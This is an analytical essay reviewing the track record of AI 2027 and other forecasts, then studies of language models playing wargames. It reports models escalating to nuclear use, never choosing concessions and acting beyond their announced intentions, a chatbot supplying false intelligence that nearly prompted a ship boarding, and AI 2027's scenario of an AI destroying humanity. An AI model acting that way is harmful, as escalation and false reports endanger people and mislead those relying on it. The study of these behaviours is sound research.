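The reader had the impression that Kokotajlo predicted technology better than its effects on society. His worst miss was expecting AI-driven censorship and persuasion to split the Western internet into separate left-wing and right-wing territories by 2026. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but none of the seven that opened between 2022 and 2024 could make the most advanced chips.

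Kokotajlo's record is impressive, but it doesn't show that the method is usually this accurate. He wrote the essay for a workshop devoted to such stories, and people remember his partly because it did well. Scott Alexander, who had helped write the sequel, said in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed exceptions.

### *AI 2027* after twenty months

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research, and has superhuman AI by the end of 2027. A Chinese rival tries to catch up, partly by theft. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and the AI destroys humanity, and another in which the Americans slow down and keep control.

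The title of *AI 2027* made the date sound firmer than it was. The project's members said in January 2026 that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the first year of its scenario *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast.

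| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the average is taken. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where the forecast did well, so the AI Futures Project averaged within each category first to keep them from dominating. Averaging all 15 directly gives a more flattering 75%, and the median is 84%. The group also had to decide which forecast to grade, because its published graph of the length of programming tasks AI could complete contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but 104% of the pace in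 a corrected version.

Forecasters in a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also expected too high a score on the programming test. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half, according to the AI Futures Project.

At 65% of the story's pace, its 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median date for fully automated programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August.

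The forecasts changed sharply in November. METR, a group that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

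The "65% of the pace" figure averages many measures for 2025, while "five months ahead" refers to one measure in late 2026. The group also failed to predict the change. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of its model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

Tadepalli (2026) largely accepted METR's findings at first but then changed his mind, as he explains in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He points out that METR measured progress at AI research, which doesn't show that AI will soon outperform experts in everything else. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. If that power grew at twice its usual rate, the faster growth could speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 even without more help from AI.

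Tadepalli's other argument is about how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to have the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. He thinks this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This is a useful check on the polls, but it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

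*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that other forecasters were also shortening their timelines and that many people were sceptical. The November update will at least be easy to score. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it does, a 65% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.12 and a 35% forecast 0.42, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed.

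US Vice President J. D. Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, but no government has credited the scenario with a change of policy.

### Were the claims about China right?

The grading of *AI 2027* barely covers China because the important Chinese decisions in the story come in 2026 and 2027. The table gives scores for the main claims about US-China rivalry in both of Kokotajlo's scenarios.

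| Claim | Scenario | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 the two countries fight over chips with export controls and tariffs | 2021 essay | Right |
| In 2024 China's leaders privately bring forward their date for taking Taiwan | 2021 essay | Nobody outside can check |
| By 2026 China has its own separate, censored internet | 2021 essay | Right, but largely true in 2021 |
| In mid-2026 China's best company is about six months behind | *AI 2027* | Roughly right |
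| In mid-2026 China starts to merge its AI research around one company | *AI 2027* | No public sign of it |
| In February 2027 China steals the leading American model | *AI 2027* | Not yet due |

Alexander counts the first claim as a miss on timing, since the main American controls began in October 2022. But Kokotajlo was describing 2024, when they were in force, and few people in 2021 were writing about a chip war. This is his best claim about China. The rest of the table gives little reason to trust either scenario's predictions of what Beijing will do. The one large Chinese decision forecast to have happened by now, the merger of AI research, doesn't seem to have happened. Such a merger also fits poorly with CNAS's finding in August that AGI isn't the main goal of China's AI community.

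In *AI 2027*, American export controls also leave China short of chips, but in reality the US government approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China. According to *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*, the project expected America to stay ahead in the near future, and so far America has.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027 and a contest over it between the United States and China. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as open or too early to judge, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. That mistake weakens the essay's argument about China, because an American lead is harder to protect when anyone can download a model that is nearly as good.

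Capability is easier to forecast than a government's decisions, partly because it often follows a trend that a writer can extend. A government's decision may depend on how a few people react to one another, and a scenario's writer has to imagine all of them. In Green and Armstrong's experiments, this kind of imagining worked much less well than role-playing.

*AI 2027* drew on wargames, according to the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. But the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise takes its pace from *AI 2027*, so a game that ends in a race towards superintelligence in 2027 doesn't independently confirm the forecast.

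### Adding odds to scenarios and games

Forecasters can put a probability on a narrow question, but the answer may mean little by itself. Scenarios connect events but don't show which are likely. In 2026 RAND published several papers on combining forecasts with other methods.

In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus start by writing several scenarios. They identify what drives each one and what early signs would show it was happening, then turn those signs into questions with definite answers. For the merger in *AI 2027*, a question might be whether China's government will order its leading AI companies to share their research by the end of June 2027. Forecasters give odds, and the planners use them to revise the scenarios. If the forecasters said 3%, the planners could still prepare for a merger but would have reason to spend more of their time on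 other scenarios. When a question resolves unexpectedly, the planners recheck their assumptions.

Another of the papers, from April, proposes combining forecasts with games to improve decisions, learning and strategic assessment in US defence organisations, according to its abstract, reproduced in Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026). In the export-ban game, for example, outside forecasters could estimate each ally's chance of agreeing, so the white cell would no longer choose between 40% and 60% on its own. The forecasters could be wrong too, but the sponsor could check their record.

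No published test appears to show that either approach makes forecasts more accurate. The abstract of Society Speaks' *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (2026) calls that method "exploratory". A third RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), presents forecasting as an addition to scenario planning and red teaming rather than a replacement for either. *Quantified Collective Intelligence* describes a similar combination that its designers had tried only a few times.

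A test of whether playing a game improves forecasts wouldn't be hard to design. Organisers could give everyone the same briefing, choose half of them at random to play a game, and have both halves forecast the same real events. They would need many events, because one result is almost no evidence of whether the game helped. For example, a player who moves from 50% to 70% after the game improves their Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09 if the event happens, and worsens it to 0.49 if it doesn't.

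## Can language models stand in for human players?

A language model can read a briefing, play a government and explain its move within minutes, so planners hope it will remove the main limit on wargames, which is how little time busy people have for them. League and Dawson (2026), of the nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, expect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players will make hundreds of runs possible in hours, where human players manage dozens over months. Planners also like the idea of a Red team that is always available and can play repeatedly without boredom or career concerns affecting its moves.

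Organisers could have a model write the scenario, rule on moves or play a side. A model that does one of these jobs well may do another badly.

### Writing and ruling

The case for using language models is strongest in writing. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, oppose replacing human players but want models to draft injects, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, and look for contradictions in a scenario before play. They would also use models to find patterns in the notes afterwards. People can check a draft before any player sees it, so a mistake does little harm. The risk grows if the same model writes the scenario and then plays Red, because both will reflect the same assumptions.

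Panda and Reddie suggest using a model to help the white cell judge quickly whether an unusual move is plausible. A model that made the rulings itself would have all the power of a human umpire, including the power to set the odds in the export-ban game. But organisers could test it more thoroughly than they could test a human, by asking the same question a hundred times, rewording it, or reversing the order of the arguments, and seeing how much the odds changed.

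There is little evidence on how well language models adjudicate wargames. Of the two best-documented games described below, one had a scripted story and the other calculated results with a formula. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies traditional wargame adjudication to AI systems that grade other AI systems' work. One of the papers it cites proposes replacing a single AI judge with a panel of different models, though models trained on similar text may share a bias.

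### 214 experts and three models

The most careful comparison of human and AI players is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University study. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis set in 2026. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts face many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the president, whose priorities are, in order, protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships, and avoiding escalation.

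In the first move, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told each team, at random, that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained. The second move began after the president had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. Teams then planned a response to China, which wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were. Across both moves, they could choose from 21 actions.

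The researchers gave the same material to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They asked each model to write a six-person team's conversation and then state the team's choices. They ran 80 games for each set-up.

| | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference from the experts | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
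| Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The models' answers mostly matched the experts' on the broad questions. China's attitude changed what the experts recommended, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, and GPT-3.5 differed only in responding to the crew's training.

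GPT-3.5 scores best as a substitute for people in the first row of the table, but that row weights every action equally, so opening fire counts no more than raising defence production. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the newer models to fire on the Chinese vessels. It fired more often when the researchers added the president's priorities to its briefing, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

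In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, so they weren't simply more warlike. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon for automated targeting. The last row of the table shows a clearer difference. Expert teams that began by de-escalating avoided aggressive action in the second move about a third of the time, compared with only 14% for GPT-4o's teams.

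In the simulated conversations, players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to, a pattern that Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Longer conversations led to more aggressive choices and more actions in total, so an organiser who picked the length for convenience would unknowingly affect how aggressive the team was.

The researchers then described every player on a team as a strict pacifist in some runs and as an aggressive sociopath in others. This made no significant difference to any model's choices in either move. With 80 games in each set-up, a gap of 16 percentage points in how often teams chose an action would have been significant, so any effect must have been fairly small. This is a serious problem for an AI Red team, because a sponsor who wants to test a plan against both a cautious opponent and a reckless one may find that they play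 the same way.

Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold better discussions, and the three models they tested are now old. Most later work has focused on whether models are too quick to use nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear use in 95% of games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, against one another and against copies of themselves. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

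In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level Payne counts as using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. In 76% of games, at least one side reached the level of threatening an all-out nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). According to the article, older models also escalated readily in a 2024 simulation at Stanford.

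The 95% needs some care. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the announcement from King's College London, gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and says that crossing the tactical threshold was less common. That is true for each player taken separately: Claude crossed it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne's measure also appears to count every action from a tactical strike upwards, including two that are only threats. On three occasions a side threatened an all-out attack before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

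The game also included accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of escalating by one to three steps. The step above "Nuclear Threat" was a tactical strike, so an accident could turn a threat into an attack. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents that occurred after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Without the accidents and the empty threats, the 95% figure might be somewhat lower, though probably still high.

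The rules matter more, because they discouraged concessions. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession would normally lose ground, and no outcome was good for both sides. Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, players read that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave where a concession could bring peace.

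The models still behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini threatened all-out nuclear war within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, although one side was slowly losing territory.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six open-ended games. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns while Gemini learned to dismiss its threats, then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th. Payne attributes the difference to the deadline but accepts that its effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines were also the ones about national survival and pre-emptive attack. The last turns of Intelligence Rising showed that human players have a similar problem when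 a game is about to end.

### Three explanations

League and Dawson expected the same result but didn't get it. They put two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute into a crisis and let the models set their own goals and write their own moves. The models staged nuclear demonstrations but did not go to war. League and Dawson then gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

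League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. That is enough to show that their first two versions differ from Payne's game, because if nuclear use were 95% likely, even two runs in a row without it would happen only one time in 400. They suspect the explicit objective explains the difference, but they have too few runs to show this, and Payne's models also chose from a menu while theirs did not. The models themselves may also differ, since their article doesn't name the ones they used.

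Panda and Reddie blame the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few people have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts only in private, so those doubts don't appear in the training data.

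Payne puts more weight on later training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they prefer. He suggests that this taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that a deadline could overcome. (Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis almost the other way round, as training that makes models escalate.)

These explanations can all be partly right. A model may have learned from Cold War books how a state behaves when it is determined to win, and act that way only when told to win. Another set of AI simulations also suggests that the game's design affects the outcome. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that nuclear use usually stayed limited and that the most common results were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. Payne's rules, by contrast, always produced a winner.

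### An experiment that could settle it

League and Dawson propose keeping the scenario and the model version the same and changing only the goals and the way players move. Existing results cover three of the four combinations of goals and ways of moving.

| | Model writes its own moves | Model picks from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| Model sets its own goals | League and Dawson, first two versions: no nuclear attack | Neither study |
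| Game supplies the goal | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear attacks | Payne: tactical threshold reached in 95% of games |

They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. With 100 runs in each box, a gap of about 14 percentage points between two boxes would be statistically significant. If nuclear use varied mainly by row, the objective would be the cause, and if it varied mainly by column, the cause would be the menu. If nuclear use were high in all four boxes, the cause would be the model or something the versions shared, such as the scenario.

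This design couldn't test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because every run would use a model with the same training. To test it, researchers could take two copies of a model whose weights are public, train one further on writing about restraint and ending wars, and train the other on the same amount of unrelated text. If the first copy then used nuclear weapons less often in the same game, training text would be at least part of the cause.

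Even large studies can fail to separate the effects of different changes to a prompt. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests leading models on nuclear decisions, adds sentences to some prompts to describe a threat to the state's existence or to draw attention to particular kinds of nuclear weapon. But its questions about escalation never use the existential threat alone, so the results can't show how much that sentence affects the models' answers by itself.

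To learn whether models can replace people, the organisers would also need people to play all four versions. Human players told to settle a border dispute on their own terms might use nuclear weapons too. If they did so about as often as the models, that would be evidence that models can stand in for people, even if the rate was alarming.

### Playing somebody in particular

A red team has to behave like a specific government, and a model with the right general level of aggression could still fail at that. Payne gave one of his invented leaders a cautious, intellectual character and the other an unpredictable, dramatic one, but each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. Payne offers this as evidence that the Cold War setting hadn't determined the results, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a model to play a particular person. The characters did affect the models' explanations.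 Claude and Gemini, playing the unpredictable leader, both described unpredictability as a useful tool, so an organiser who read only the explanations might conclude that the model was playing the part well.

The models also judged opponents by their own behavior, a mistake that red cells are meant to prevent. Claude often went further than it had announced once a game reached the nuclear level. GPT-5.2, which mostly did what it announced, interpreted this as a loss of control and missed the possibility that it was deliberate. Payne calls this projection, and the term in a British red-teaming handbook is mirror-imaging.

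In George Mason University's 2026 game about NATO and the Arctic, the language models played states as too rational. Real governments sometimes gamble, as Japan did in 1941, and a Red team that never gambles will make Blue's plans look safer than they are.

A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In a series of games about the Napoleonic wars, League and Dawson found that France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened beforehand. A game about chips or advanced AI has no history to repeat, but there are thousands of articles about what Beijing will do, so a model playing China could fluently restate what Blue's analysts and their colleagues have already published.

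Running the game more times won't reveal this kind of error, so League and Dawson suggest comparing different models, instructions and languages. They cite research in which models gave answers more favorable to governments that tightly control the press when asked in those countries' languages. A model playing Red might therefore behave differently in Mandarin, though nobody knows whether it would be more accurate.

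None of these studies compares a model's moves with what a real government later did. Researchers could borrow Green and Armstrong's method and have models play the parties to a real dispute, but a model may recognise an old case even with the names changed and recall how it ended. A fair test would need disputes that ended after the model was trained. Matlin and Riedl describe five failure modes for language models in wargames and ask for an auditable safety case, a written argument that a system is safe for a stated use, with evidence that outsiders can check.

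League and Dawson accept Panda and Reddie's point that we can learn about models from games between them, but not about how people would fight. They think such games are still worth running because people will probably make future decisions together with AI. In that case, what happens when a president's staff rely on a model matters more than whether a model can imitate a president.

### The Chinese ship

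In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a news agency's summary of the CNN story carried by The Straits Times. Officials called off the operation after finding that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

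The account rests on anonymous sources, four according to the summary, and US Central Command did not immediately comment. CNN didn't say what the ship was actually carrying. If the account is right, a model supplied a false fact, and people nearly acted on it before others caught the mistake. No model chose to escalate. Payne's game couldn't have revealed this danger, because its models played the leaders and its designer supplied the intelligence.

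A game with human players could test how AI advice affects people's decisions. *Play to prevent* (European Leadership Network, 2025) recommends experimental wargames for studying how AI that advises decision-makers might change a nuclear crisis. Organisers could give many staff teams the same report about a ship, containing the same error, and tell half of them that an analyst wrote it and half that an analyst wrote it with a chatbot. They would record how many teams in each group asked to see the underlying evidence and how many recommended boarding the ship.

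Telling the Stanford experts that an AI weapon was accurate or inaccurate made no significant difference to what they recommended, which gives some reason to doubt that a label would be enough. This evidence is limited because the label described a weapon rather than an intelligence report, and with 48 teams split evenly, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 28 percentage points. But if officials give as little weight to a warning about a chatbot, the staff will need a rule requiring someone to check the original evidence before anyone boards a ship. The organisers could test that rule too, by giving some teams a day to decide and others an hour.
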